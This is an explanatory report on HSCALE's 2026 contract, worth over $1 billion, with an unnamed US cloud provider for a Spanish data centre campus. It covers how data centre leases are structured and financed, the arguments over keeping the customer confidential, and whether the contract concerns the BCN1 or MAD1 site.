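# HSCALE's billion-dollar data centre contract in Spain with an unnamed US cloud provider

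## How cloud companies rent data centres before they are built

On 9 September 2026 HSCALE, a European data centre developer owned by the investment firm Bain Capital and Hamburg's Aquila Group, announced a long-term contract worth more than $1 billion with a US cloud provider. The contract is for a campus under construction in Spain, and the first part should be ready in 2027. HSCALE did not name the provider or say where in Spain the campus is.

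A cloud provider rents out computing and storage over the internet, from data centres that it owns or leases. A hyperscale data centre is one that a developer builds for one of a handful of very large cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, usually at tens of megawatts (MW) or more. A hyperscale campus puts several of these buildings on one plot, often with its own substation. Each building holds racks of servers and the network equipment that connects them. Much of the other equipment keeps the servers powered and cool: transformers, batteries that bridge the first moments of a power cut, backup generators, chillers and pumps. Servers that lose their cooling fail within minutes, according to *Watt's the difference?* (2026), a guide to data centre leases by the law firm Torys.

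Developers measure these buildings by electricity more than by floor area. IT load is the power available to the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its IT equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. A hypothetical building with an IT load of 10 MW and a PUE of 1.2 would draw 12 MW with every server at full power. The extra 2 MW, a sixth of the total, would go to cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Torys warns that cooling can take close to half of a data centre's energy, which would imply a PUE near 2.

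Announcements often give only a campus's total power or only its IT load, and the two can differ substantially. Construction Owners' *Applied Digital Secures $7.5B Hyperscaler Lease* reports that a tenant is leasing 300 MW of IT load at the US developer Applied Digital's 430 MW campus. The ratio of the two figures, 1.43, is not necessarily the campus's PUE, since a developer may also secure power for the hottest days or for later buildings.

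### Why they rent some and build the rest

About a third of the live capacity of ten leading hyperscalers was in leased facilities at the end of 2025, according to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026). Microsoft leased around 40% of its capacity, Amazon's cloud arm 30%, Google 20% and Meta 12%, while Oracle leased nearly all of its capacity. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the leased share at just over 40%. The share is rising, and DC Byte finds that leased sites make up 44% of the hyperscale capacity under construction or committed.

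Money is a large part of the reason cloud companies rent. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that the hyperscalers' spending plans have outgrown the cash their businesses generate, and that renting the building leaves more for the servers. Renting also hedges against uncertainty about how much and what kind of computing they will need.

Renting costs more, though. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl and agreed to lease the campus back from their joint venture. The venture's bonds paid about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own debt, a difference that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates as $5.7 billion in extra interest. In return, Meta got four-year leases that it can decline to renew and kept most of the obligation off its balance sheet, but it had to give the bondholders a guarantee.

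Van Nieuwerburgh also lists speed as a reason to rent, but the evidence for this is weaker. DC Byte found that leased and self-built projects both take about five and a half quarters from the start of construction to live operation. Any time saved comes before construction, if the developer already holds the land, permits and power. That can still be a lot of time in Spain, where the law firm Slaughter and May estimates that getting from a grid application to a live connection takes 30 to 40 months on an optimistic view.

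In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft disclosed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that it had signed but that had not yet begun. It had also committed $34.6 billion to constructing and improving buildings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lease figure includes up to 20 years of payments on each lease.

### From an empty site to a renewed lease

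The developer usually starts by buying or leasing land, seeking planning permission and applying for a grid connection. It pays for the land and power before it has any income. In Spain, the connection depends on a grid access permit, which gives the right to draw a stated amount of power at a stated point on the grid. The invented building needs a permit for at least 12 MW, because 10 MW would leave no power for cooling. For a 78 MW campus in Amsterdam, Pure DC secured planning permission and 100 megavolt-amperes of power through a private substation, according to Peck in *Pure DC signs Europe’s largest hyperscale DC lease for 2025*.

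A lease signed before the building is finished is called a pre-lease, and pre-leases are now the norm in North America. *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), by the property services firm CBRE, reports that tenants had already taken more than 80% of the capacity under construction in the eight main markets by mid-2026. Because these tenants cannot inspect a finished building, *Data Centers* (2026), a guide by another law firm, Orrick, advises them to check whether the landlord has run sites of similar size, can afford to finish construction, and has a competitor among its investors. The lease then sets the power, the design standard, the dates and the tests the building must pass.

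Once the lease is signed, the developer can borrow. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) describes construction loans that typically run for three to five years, covering construction and the first period of operation. Before releasing money, lenders typically expect the lease and a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price. Once the tenant is paying rent, the developer replaces the loan with cheaper long-term debt. In practice, an owner with enough capital can start building before signing a lease. HSCALE described its Spanish campus as already well progressed when it announced its customer.

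Landlords usually hand over data centres in phases. The ready-for-service (RFS) date is when the tenant can begin installing and running equipment, and each building or hall on a campus may have its own. Suppose the 10 MW building has two halls of 5 MW and the second opens six months after the first. If rent starts hall by hall, the landlord collects three quarters of a full year's rent in the first twelve months. A "first RFS date" alone therefore doesn't show when the whole campus will be earning rent.

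Each hall must pass acceptance tests before the tenant takes it, and delays are expensive. CBRE reports that shortages of electrical and mechanical equipment have stretched fit-outs from weeks to several months. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which the tenant can terminate the lease because the building is late.

Tenants pay rent on committed power, whether or not they use it. Rent is usually quoted per kW-month, meaning one kilowatt of capacity for one month. At an assumed $120 per kW-month, the invented building earns 10,000 × $120 × 12, or $14.4 million a year. This calculation uses the 10 MW of IT load, not the 12 MW drawn from the grid. Published averages are a poor guide to rents on whole campuses. The record $196.25 that CBRE reported for the second half of 2025, for example, was an asking rent for lots of 250 to 500 kW, a small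 fraction of the building's capacity.

Contract value is the total a tenant is due to pay over the term, normally without discounting later payments. Over 15 years at a flat rent, the building's contract value is $216 million. If the rent rises by 2.5% a year, the total is $258 million. Discounted at 7% a year, the flat-rent total is worth about $131 million on the day rent begins. A headline value is therefore hard to interpret without the term and the annual increase.

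Renewal options can raise a lease's stated value further. The AI cloud company Fluidstack committed $7 billion to lease 245 MW from the developer Hut 8 for 15 years. Three five-year renewal options would raise the total to about $17.7 billion, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025). The developer earns the larger sum only if the tenant chooses to renew. Cleary Gottlieb notes that a tenant may leave an ageing site for a newer and cheaper one, particularly if new chips need more power and cooling than the old building can supply.

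### Who pays for what

The landlord pays for the building, and the tenant pays for the servers and normally the electricity, even where the landlord receives the bill first. All other terms are negotiable.

| Cost | Who normally pays | In the 10 MW building |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building, power and cooling plant | Landlord | $80–140 million, once |
| Servers and network equipment | Tenant | Often more than the building |
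| Electricity | Tenant, directly or through the landlord | Up to about 105,000 MWh a year |
| Property tax, insurance, maintenance | Tenant under a triple-net lease; otherwise largely the landlord | Varies with the lease |
| Rent | Tenant | $14.4 million a year |

The first row shows the landlord's capital expenditure (capex), as a range scaled up from Cleary Gottlieb's estimate of $8 million to $14 million per MW for an AI-ready building without servers. With servers and AI chips, the firm's estimate is $21 million to $31 million per MW. Van Nieuwerburgh's is higher, at $8.2 billion for a 200 MW AI training centre, or $41 million per MW, of which the building and its power infrastructure account for about a third. Estimates of server costs vary widely, and a data centre's quoted "investment" can differ by a factor of three or more depending on whether it includes servers. Developers usually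 leave them out of the capex they announce.

The landlord and tenant have to agree who pays if electricity is wasted. If the tenant pays for everything the meter records, it also pays for inefficient cooling, so some leases contain efficiency benchmarks. If the building's PUE were 1.4 instead of 1.2, it would draw 14 MW at full load and use about 17,500 MWh more a year. The Next Web's *A $1bn Spanish data centre deal, with no customer and no address* reports an average Spanish wholesale price of around €44 per MWh in early 2026. At that price, the extra electricity would cost roughly €770,000 a year before network charges and taxes. Landlords can protect themselves with "take or pay" clauses, which CBRE says are spreading in the United States. These oblige the tenant to pay for 60% to 85% of its allocated power even if it uses less.

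Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays for property tax, insurance and maintenance, but the landlord may still do the maintenance work, such as servicing the generators. In one common arrangement, described in Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, the landlord maintains everything except the tenant's own property.

### Why lenders care about the signature

An empty data centre is awkward collateral because it is built for one kind of user, and perhaps to one customer's design. A signed lease gives the lender rent payments to rely on instead. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) says that when a rating agency rates a bond backed by a leased data centre, it is in substance rating the lease.

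To see why, suppose the invented building costs $110 million and the developer borrows 70% of that, $77 million, at 6.5% over 15 years. The yearly payment is about $8.2 million, which the $14.4 million of rent covers 1.8 times if the tenant bears the running costs. The loan is repaid by the end of the initial term, so repayment doesn't depend on the tenant renewing. If the tenant could leave after seven years and did, about $50 million of debt would remain, with no rent to repay it. Clifford Chance therefore treats a tenant's right to terminate without cause as unacceptable in a rated deal, and advises that any other exit should carry a fee based on the remaining debt. Rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that the tenant is free to decline.

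The value of the lease also depends on the credit of whoever has to pay under it. By Van Nieuwerburgh's tally, in February 2026 the agency S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its top rating, Oracle BBB, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave B+, which is below investment grade. If the tenant named in the lease is a subsidiary, lenders will want the parent's guarantee at signing. Clifford Chance compares two bond issues from the same developer, six weeks apart. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower where a highly rated hyperscaler was the tenant than where one guaranteed an unrated tenant. Timing and construction terms also differed, so the firm says only that the gap is consistent with a reward for the stronger tenant.

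### Leases, reservations and memoranda

Companies announce several kinds of agreement as "deals", and most would not be enough to secure a construction loan. A lease obliges the landlord to deliver stated capacity and the tenant to pay for it over a stated term. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend, and normally lets either withdraw without paying rent. A reservation falls between the two. The developer holds capacity for a customer for a time, perhaps for a fee, but the customer has not yet agreed to take it.

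Large leases often come with weaker rights to more capacity. Fluidstack leased 245 MW from Hut 8 and obtained a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more, if the site gets the power. Hut 8 must approach Fluidstack first about that capacity, and Fluidstack can decline. The $7 billion doesn't include this extra capacity, which could be about four times the size of the lease.

BCLP's *Data center tenancy agreements* (2026) explains that a tenant expanding across several countries may settle liability, security and other general terms once in a master agreement, then sign a separate order for each site with the commitments specific to it. HSCALE said its Spanish contract also provides a framework for further projects across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Such a framework produces no rent until the parties sign for a particular building. Even a signed lease can be conditional. Microsoft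 states that some of the arrangements in its $329.1 billion total depend on contractual conditions that have not yet been met.

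## The contract HSCALE announced in September 2026

HSCALE announced its Spanish agreement through the distribution service Business Wire, using the terms "deal", "agreement" and "contract value" but never "lease". The agreement is probably a lease or something close to one, since HSCALE gave a value and a ready-for-service date for it. But companies sometimes put large sums on non-binding memoranda, so the wording doesn't show how firmly the customer has committed.

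### What HSCALE stated and what it left out

HSCALE put the contract's value at "over US$1 billion" but didn't say what that figure covers. It could include optional renewals, or electricity that HSCALE buys and bills to the customer at cost. HSCALE called the contract long-term but didn't give its length. A billion dollars is $100 million a year over ten years or $50 million a year over twenty, and the ten-year contract would normally rent about twice as much capacity.

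HSCALE also put the project's capex at about $1 billion. It is unclear whether this covers the whole campus or only the buildings for this customer. HSCALE wrote that the agreement "anchors" the development, and an anchor tenant is often the first of several large tenants. If both sums describe the same buildings, and "over" doesn't mean far over, the customer would pay little more during the whole contract than the buildings cost. That would be a poor deal for the landlord, so the two sums may well cover different things. HSCALE mentioned "committed capital" but didn't say how much it had spent or whether it would borrow the rest.

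HSCALE said the first ready-for-service date is in 2027 but did not give the month, and it gave no date for the last part of the campus. Its statement that the campus is "already well progressed" could describe a finished shell or a site with only foundations.

HSCALE described the campus as one of the largest data centres under construction in Spain but did not give its size. Because the Spanish market is still small, a campus could fit that description without being especially large. According to The Next Web, Spain had 439 MW of installed data centre capacity at the end of 2025, so a 50 MW campus would add more than a tenth to the national total.

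The framework for further projects covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a standard sales region for technology companies. HSCALE's published plans include Dubai but no African city. The company didn't name a second site for this customer or put a value on later projects.

HSCALE promised "ample job creation" during construction and some permanent roles, but gave no numbers. Pure DC gave figures for its Amsterdam campus, which also has an unnamed customer. According to ITPro's *Pure DC’s announces 'Europe’s largest standalone hyperscale data center lease' in Amsterdam*, the developer expects the project to create more than 1,000 jobs, and about 80 permanent ones once it is complete.

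The omissions make the contract hard to assess. Besides the customer and the site, HSCALE withheld the capacity in megawatts, so outsiders can't calculate the rent per megawatt from the contract value, even if they guess the contract's length. It also didn't say whether a parent company guarantees the payments or who pays for the electricity, and it didn't mention any right to end the contract early or any conditions still to be met. HSCALE's only explanation was that the "counterparty’s identity and detailed commercial terms remain confidential."

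### Who HSCALE is

Aquila Group, which invests mainly in clean energy and infrastructure, set up HSCALE in 2020 under the name AQ Compute, although HSCALE gives 2025 as its founding year. AQ Compute opened its first data centre, near Oslo, in 2024. It had projects under way in Barcelona and Milan by October of that year, when Bain Capital (2024) announced that it was buying 80% of the company. Aquila kept the other 20%.

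The two owners talked of investing several billion euros, including several hundred million from Aquila. Neither disclosed the price of Bain's stake. The stake was Bain's first data centre investment in Europe, though it had already built up Bridge Data Centres in Asia and backed the developer DC BLOX in the United States.

Bain relaunched AQ Compute as HSCALE in 2025. Data Center Map's *hscale BCN1* dates the name change to May, and the official launch followed in June at an industry congress in Cannes. The company had sold colocation, meaning space in a data centre that several customers may share, but it now builds whole sites, each to suit one very large customer. Its new chief executive, Oliver Schiebel, had run Mainova WebHouse, a German data centre company.

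At the relaunch, Bain Capital said the management team had together delivered 6.85 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity. They must have delivered nearly all of that at previous employers, because HSCALE had only one open site. Their experience is relevant to a customer choosing a landlord, but it doesn't show that HSCALE delivers on time.

Aquila's continuing role is mostly about electricity. Its subsidiary Aquila Clean Energy develops and runs renewable power plants, and HSCALE presents access to them as an advantage over developers that have to buy power from other companies.

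At the relaunch, Bain also claimed a pipeline of more than 1 GW, which HSCALE repeated in September 2026. A pipeline can include projects at any stage, and very little of this one exists yet. The table below combines planned IT loads from HSCALE's home page in spring 2026 with dates and building details from the Datacenters.com directory pages *Hscale*, *Hscale: BCN1* and *Hscale: MAD1*. The later capacity figure, date and status for Milan come from *HSCALE doubles Milan data centre capacity to 250MW* (Salivio, 2026).

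| Campus | Planned IT load | Target date | Status by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo region, first site | 200 MW across all three Oslo sites | 2024 | Open |
| Oslo region, two more sites | Included above | Q2 2027 and Q4 2028 | Planned |
| Barcelona | 50 MW | Q4 2026 | 10 MW under construction |
| Madrid | 192 MW | Q3 2028 | Power application under way |
| Milan, two sites | 165 MW; later 250 MW of "committed capacity" | 2028 | Pre-construction and procurement |

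The planned IT loads add up to 607 MW, or 692 MW with the later Milan figure. The rest of the gigawatt may be in cities where HSCALE has announced projects but published few details, such as Frankfurt, Zurich and Dubai. Or HSCALE may be counting grid power, which can be much higher than IT load. In Barcelona, for example, it has 80 megavolt-amperes of power for 50 MW of planned IT load. Bain's 2025 list of locations also included Zaragoza, in north-eastern Spain, but HSCALE didn't name the city in its September 2026 announcement.

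Bain's claim in 2025 that more than 100 MW was "already under construction" is harder to reconcile with these details. A year later, the directory listed only 10 MW under construction in Barcelona, while Milan was still in pre-construction and Madrid was waiting for power. Work near Oslo could account for the difference. Bain may also have counted the full planned load of every campus where building had begun, in which case the 2025 figure is a poor measure of how much was being built.

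Besides paying rent, a billion-dollar customer helps a company at this stage borrow, and shows other cloud companies that one of their peers has trusted HSCALE with a large order. It could also raise the price if Bain ever sells part of the business. Bain is already discussing a similar sale in Asia, where the Canadian pension fund La Caisse is the leading bidder for a stake in Bridge Data Centres, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake in Bain’s Bridge Data Centres* (2026). Those talks don't concern HSCALE, but they suggest why a developer would publicise a contract when it can't name the customer.

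### Who the customer could be

HSCALE called the customer a "major US cloud provider" in the headline of its announcement, the only part that gives the customer's nationality. Elsewhere HSCALE called it a "leading global cloud platform provider" and a "significant global cloud provider".

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest sellers of general cloud computing, fit this wording easily. Oracle fits too, and all four rent data centres. Meta fits less well because, although it is a hyperscaler, it has built its data centres mainly to run its own services. *The Rise of Data Centres in Spain*, by de Santiago Forn and Gómez, does name Meta alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google as an investor in Spanish infrastructure.

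CoreWeave is harder to rule out. It is an American cloud computing company that already has equipment in Barcelona. Baxtel's *hscale*, an entry in a data centre directory, mentions a first phase of 10,224 Nvidia H200 chips that CoreWeave has in another company's building there. CoreWeave specialises in AI computing, and few people would describe it as a leading global cloud platform. But press releases often exaggerate, so the wording alone doesn't exclude it.

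The other clues don't narrow the list much. HSCALE mentioned Spain's "established availability zones", which are groups of data centres that a cloud company runs separately so that a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. A company that already has zones in Spain would have a reason to rent nearby, but Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have cloud regions there, and HSCALE was describing the Spanish market in general.

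Economía Digital's *Las tecnológicas estadounidenses elevan su apuesta por los centros de datos españoles* (2026) reported later in September that AI's growth and a lack of capacity in the United States were pushing the big cloud companies to look for space in Spain. Several of them could have been looking for a campus like this one at the same time, so demand doesn't identify the customer either.

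Nobody appears to have publicly identified the customer by early December 2026. When HSCALE announced the deal, The Next Web searched in English, Spanish and Catalan and found no report, company statement, planning document or grid filing that named the customer or the site. It also said the Spanish business press hadn't covered the deal, which is surprising for an investment of this size. News of the project has been scarce since then, and as of 25 November, Baxtel's news list for HSCALE had nothing after the September announcement. The customer could be any of the four large cloud companies, and there is no good reason in the public evidence to prefer one.

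### The argument over confidentiality

The Next Web was the announcement's main critic. Besides noting the missing names, it pointed out that neither of the two Spanish campuses on HSCALE's website had a ready-for-service date in 2027. It also noted that HSCALE announced the contract a day before the end of a public consultation on a draft decree. Under the decree, data centres could lose their grid connection if they failed to meet new energy and other standards.

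The dates are inconsistent, and HSCALE could have cleared that up in a sentence. The timing is weaker evidence. The Next Web didn't show that HSCALE chose the date because of the consultation, and it is hard to see what the company would have gained from that. A press release that doesn't name a site or give a capacity in megawatts is unlikely to sway a ministry. The government approved the decree on 20 November, according to *Spain will make big data centers prove 80% green power* (Winer, 2026).

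HSCALE says it has a customer but has declined to name it, so the article's title, which describes a deal "with no customer", is slightly overstated. Companies in this industry often withhold customers' names, for several ordinary reasons.

Competition between cloud companies is one reason to keep a customer's name secret. Rivals who knew the name, the place and the opening date could work out where the customer is adding capacity and roughly when it can start selling it. The customer may also want to announce new capacity itself, when it suits its sales. For both reasons, the customer is often the one who asks for secrecy, and a young developer is in no position to refuse.

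Price is another reason to withhold details. A landlord doesn't want its next tenant to know what the last one paid, and a tenant doesn't want other landlords to know what it was willing to pay. Anyone who has the contract value, the megawatts and the term can work out the average rent, so withholding any of the three helps keep it private. HSCALE published the value but not the megawatts or the term. Pure DC published the megawatts and its own investment of over €1 billion, but ITPro's report doesn't include a contract value.

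Developers can also cite security, since knowing whose servers are in which building could help an attacker. This is a weaker reason for keeping a whole campus secret, because a hyperscale data centre is very hard to hide and its planning file is often public.

Another reason for secrecy, and the one residents have most cause to resent, is to avoid opposition. A famous American company attracts more attention than a little-known developer. Baxtel reports that more than 1,000 people gathered in Milan on 10 October to oppose new data centres in Lombardy, where HSCALE plans its two Italian campuses. Nothing indicates that the protesters had HSCALE's sites in mind, but a developer watching them could reasonably conclude that publicity is risky.

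They object that they can't judge a project properly without knowing who will use it. The user affects how the site runs. A campus that trains AI models may draw power in a different pattern from one that hosts company databases, and may need different cooling. If a developer promises that a campus will run on renewable power or bring permanent jobs, it also helps to know whether the user has agreed to this and has kept similar promises elsewhere.

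Grid planners also need to know which data centre projects are real. The Next Web cites consultation documents from Spain's environment ministry, which say that data centres already hold about 12 GW of grid access. The ministry puts the country's need at 3.5 to 4 GW by 2030. On those figures, at least two thirds of the granted capacity would go unused in 2030 while other applicants wait for a connection. A signed contract with a rich, well-known customer is some of the best evidence available that a project is real.

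HSCALE's defenders could reply that a developer can keep a customer's name from the press and still show the contract to a ministry or grid operator in confidence. The grid operator can also study the connection without knowing whose servers will use it, from technical data such as the maximum load and how quickly it may change. This seems like a good answer to the planners' concern, provided that someone in government asks to see the contract.

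Residents also have a partial answer. Noise limits, water use, building heights and backup generators affect the neighbours the same way whoever rents the halls. Planning conditions apply to the site, so they should still hold if the first tenant is replaced after 15 years. EU rules also require large operating data centres to report their energy use. On this view, the customer's name is interesting but not essential, and residents should direct their questions to the developer.

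That defence only works if residents know which developer and which site to ask about, and HSCALE's announcement doesn't give them this information. Someone living near its Barcelona land or south-west of Madrid can't tell whether the contract concerns the nearby campus. HSCALE said it intends to "work closely with surrounding communities", but didn't name them.

Other landlords have disclosed more. Pure DC kept its customer's name secret but published the campus's location in Amsterdam's Westpoort district, its three 85-metre towers, the size of its grid connection and its PUE of 1.2. With those details, Westpoort residents can judge most of the campus's effects on their neighbourhood without knowing who rents it. ACS Group (2026) named the campus and gave an IT load of about 140 MW when it announced a lease near Dallas.

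HSCALE has a reasonable commercial case for withholding the customer's name, but that case doesn't extend very easily to the location and the megawatts, which affect the neighbours and the grid. HSCALE might answer that naming the site would give away the customer. This concern has some merit, since ITPro observed after Pure DC's announcement that the Netherlands has only two major hyperscale operators, Google and Microsoft. But Pure DC accepted that risk, and it looks smaller in Spain, where at least four companies fit HSCALE's description.

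## Which Spanish campus the contract concerns

HSCALE lists two Spanish sites, BCN1 near Barcelona and MAD1 near Madrid. The contract is probably for BCN1, the only one where HSCALE has reported construction. HSCALE hasn't confirmed this inference, which is based on public descriptions of the sites, and neither site matches the announcement on every point.

### BCN1, near Barcelona

BCN1 occupies about four hectares of Parc de l'Alba, a science and business park some 20 km from Barcelona, between Cerdanyola del Vallès and Sant Cugat del Vallès. HSCALE plans five two-storey data centre buildings there, plus a shared ancillary building, with 50 MW of IT load in total. If the five have equal capacity, the 10 MW under construction corresponds to one building.

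HSCALE describes the campus's two separate power feeds as "secured", according to Datacenters.com's *Hscale*. At the planned PUE of 1.2, the full campus would draw 60 MW, so the supply of 80 megavolt-amperes (MVA) looks ample. The campus needs a working substation and cables before any servers can run, and it is unclear from "secured" whether these are in place.

The land once belonged to Cerámicas Catalonia, a distributor of building materials. Market sources cited in Legal Dealmaker's *RJ advises Cerámicas Catalonia on RE sale to Aquila Capital* put the investment at €300 million and the capacity at 40 MW. In September 2022, AQ Compute, as HSCALE was then called, gave the capacity as 50 MW and expected to open the data centre in mid or late 2024, according to *AQ Compute to open a 50MW green data center in Barcelona* (2022), a notice from the Catalan government's investment agency.

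The opening has been delayed repeatedly since then. When AQ Compute announced the start of construction in July 2024, it expected to complete the first phase in 2025, according to the same agency's *With the start of construction of our data center in Barcelona* (2024). HSCALE's website later gave the fourth quarter of 2026, which made the project about two years late even before the contract announcement gave a date in 2027.

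According to the 2024 notice, GSE, which had built for Aquila before, was the general contractor, PQI was the design partner and CBRE managed the project. The campus was then planned to have 60 MW, which may be the same 50 MW of IT load plus cooling and other overheads. The first building was planned to have 15 MW, but HSCALE later reported 10 MW under construction.

A municipal record may show how far the permits had got. In August 2025 the town council of Cerdanyola del Vallès opened a public consultation on an environmental licence for the first phase of a data centre on the road to Sant Cugat (Ajuntament de Cerdanyola del Vallès, 2025). The applicant, Conesite Investments, wanted to run a building called "Data 1" and a multi-use building with offices and parking. Anyone could inspect the file and object within 30 working days.

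The description resembles BCN1, which also combines numbered phases with a multipurpose building, but the notice doesn't mention HSCALE, AQ Compute or Aquila. It could also refer to a two-phase data centre that the American developer Panattoni plans a few hundred metres away. The Institut Català del Sòl (2023), the Catalan government's land agency, publicised the sale of that plot in April 2023, the month Conesite applied. The multipurpose building makes BCN1 the better fit, but a company register showing who owns Conesite would be much stronger evidence.

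If the application is for BCN1, AQ Compute announced the start of construction a year before the council consulted the public on the environmental licence. That isn't necessarily irregular, since this licence covers running the data centre and building works normally need a separate permit. The notice records only the start of the consultation, so it doesn't show that the council granted the licence. Conesite had waited almost 28 months to reach this stage, which wasn't unusual for the town. GTR, another developer in the park, applied in April 2024 and reached the same stage 18 months later, according to a notice that the Ajuntament de Cerdanyola del Vallès (2025) published in October.

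The park has tried to attract data centres for more than a decade. By 2013 it had set aside 30,000 square metres for a cluster of them, with a 30 MW electricity supply and 24 MW of backup from a local power plant, according to PEMB (2013), Barcelona's metropolitan planning association. BCN1 alone now has more power reserved than was planned for that whole cluster. The Catalan government has since made the park one of seven areas for new data centres, according to *Centres de dades?*, the invitation to a debate held by two Catalan learned societies.

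Local politicians seem content with this. *Parc de l’Alba to Create 30,000 Jobs* (Barna News, 2026) reports that Cerdanyola's mayor, Carlos Cordón, has ruled out large logistics companies on the remaining land and wants knowledge-based industries. The article counts data centres among the businesses the park hopes to attract. Panattoni tells potential customers that the local authorities are "strongly committed" to data centres in the park. As a developer with space to fill, it has an interest in saying so, but the public land sale supports the claim.

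The number of jobs could become contentious. About 1,300 people work in the park, and the hope is to reach 30,000 eventually. The learned societies point out that data centres employ few people for the land they take up. Employers in the park also complain about poor public transport.

Local groups share the complaint about transport. They challenged the park's 2020 master plan in court, which ruled on 30 September 2026. In their statement on the ruling, *Declaració de REFEM, Cerdanyola sense Abocadors i Adenc, sobre la sentència* (Bellaterra.cat, 2026), they object that nothing guarantees a tram or a better railway station, and that the plan doesn't specify sites for schools or a health centre. These complaints are about the development of the whole park and would exist without BCN1.

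Water and waste heat are more directly HSCALE's responsibility. BCN1 is to use chilled water with free cooling, so cold outside air will do some of the cooling in place of the chillers. Such a system can circulate the same water for years, but some chillers shed their heat by evaporating a separate supply, and the specification in the directory doesn't show which kind HSCALE has chosen. HSCALE mentions "the potential for heat reuse" in its designs generally, which isn't a commitment to heat any building in Cerdanyola.

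### MAD1, south-west of Madrid

MAD1 would be nearly four times as large. HSCALE has 180,000 square metres of land for it and plans four two-storey buildings with 192 MW of IT load in total, with the first part ready in the third quarter of 2028. HSCALE hasn't published a street address, which makes it harder to match the campus to a planning file.

HSCALE plans to deliver MAD1 in 12 MW phases, each with two 6 MW halls, three to six months apart, according to Datacenters.com's *Hscale*. The campus therefore needs 16 phases. If the first opens on time in 2028, the last would open between 2032 and 2036. A customer that wanted a large block of capacity quickly would need HSCALE to build several phases at once.

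Power is the main obstacle. HSCALE's application is in two parts of 160 MVA each. One is to Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, and the other apparently involves HSCALE's sister company Aquila Clean Energy. With a PUE of 1.2, the full campus would draw about 230 MW, so neither part would be enough alone. HSCALE also plans a direct connection to a solar farm, which can't run servers overnight without storage or another supply.

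The application was still under way when HSCALE announced its contract, according to The Next Web. By Slaughter and May's optimistic estimate of 30 to 40 months from application to connection, HSCALE would have had to apply by mid-2025 to have power by the end of 2027. It may have done so, but the application date isn't public. A developer would take a considerable risk by building a large campus before knowing it could be connected.

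Baxtel lists other developers' campuses near MAD1. Echelon and Iberdrola's 160,000-square-metre campus is about four miles away, and Apto is developing a five-building campus on a former Coca-Cola bottling site in Fuenlabrada. These campuses may help MAD1 attract a cloud company that wants sites close together, but they may also compete with it for grid capacity and electrical contractors.

### How well each site fits

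HSCALE made five statements about the campus that outsiders can compare with these descriptions.

| HSCALE's statement | BCN1 | MAD1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | Fits: 10 MW under way | No construction reported |
| "Well progressed" | Plausible: work began in 2024 | Doubtful: power still pending |
| First RFS in 2027 | Listed for Q4 2026 | Listed for Q3 2028 |
| In one of Europe's largest metropolitan markets | Fits the city better than its data centre market | Fits |
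| Among Spain's largest under construction | Arguable, if planned capacity counts | Fits by planned size, if work has begun |

The first two statements are strong evidence for BCN1. A campus with no confirmed electricity supply can't be well progressed, unless HSCALE meant progress with land and designs. HSCALE also wrote that the deal supports the "expansion and development" of the campus. "Expansion" more naturally describes a site where a building is already under way, though companies use the word loosely in press releases.

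HSCALE's description of a large metropolitan market could apply to Barcelona, but a reader in the industry would probably think of Madrid first. The Next Web ranks Madrid fifth among data centre markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, ahead of Paris. Barcelona is one of Europe's larger urban areas but has much less data centre capacity. All of Catalonia has about 120 MW, according to *10 raons per dir no als megacentres de dades*, a manifesto against large data centres by Campanya contra els megacentres de dades Catalunya.

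HSCALE's claim about size is the hardest to test because the company didn't say whether it was measuring megawatts, floor area or money, or whether it meant the finished campus or only the part under construction. By planned capacity, BCN1 is well behind the property company Merlin's campus in Álava, northern Spain. MERLIN Properties' *We keep moving forward at our MERLIN Edged Bilbao-Arasur Campus in Spain* puts that campus at over 162 MW, with one building open, a second due in 2026 and a third that Merlin started in early 2026.

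BCN1 may not be the largest campus in its park. Panattoni's neighbouring project has approval for 88 MW, in phases of 42 MW and 46 MW, according to Data Center Map's *Panattoni Barcelona DC01*. The first phase was due by the end of 2026, but the directory still lists the project as planned, so HSCALE could leave it out of a ranking of campuses under construction.

Some other projects of similar size were also at an early stage. Ark Data Centres plans up to 45 MW of IT load in Barcelona's La Maquinista area, but its legal adviser, DLA Piper (2026), announced the land purchase only in May. AVAIO's 64 MW campus in Madrid is due to get power from 2028, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AVAIO to Build a 64MW AI-Ready Data Centre Campus in Madrid*. If projects like these are left out, a 50 MW campus could rank fairly high among Spanish sites under construction. Its exact rank is unclear because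 Baxtel lists a campus that Ferrovial is building north of Madrid without giving its capacity, and cloud companies also build large campuses of their own.

The claim looks weak when judged by the capacity being built. Ten megawatts would be one ordinary building, and Merlin had two under construction in Álava in 2026. HSCALE could reasonably be counting all the capacity it plans at BCN1, or it may have started more buildings since it last described the site. MAD1's 192 MW would exceed even Merlin's planned total, but it counts only if HSCALE has begun work there.

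The evidence for BCN1 is moderately good but circumstantial, and it comes largely from HSCALE's own descriptions, repeated in directories. The evidence for MAD1 is weak. MAD1 fits the grander parts of the announcement, but for the contract to concern that site, HSCALE would have had to obtain power, start building and bring the opening forward by at least three quarters without updating its website. BCN1's dates, by contrast, have only moved later.

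### Explaining the 2027 date

The simplest explanation is that BCN1 is running late and HSCALE hasn't updated its page. HSCALE announced the contract only three weeks before the fourth quarter of 2026, and a delay of a few weeks could push a December opening into 2027. Such a delay would be unsurprising given BCN1's record.

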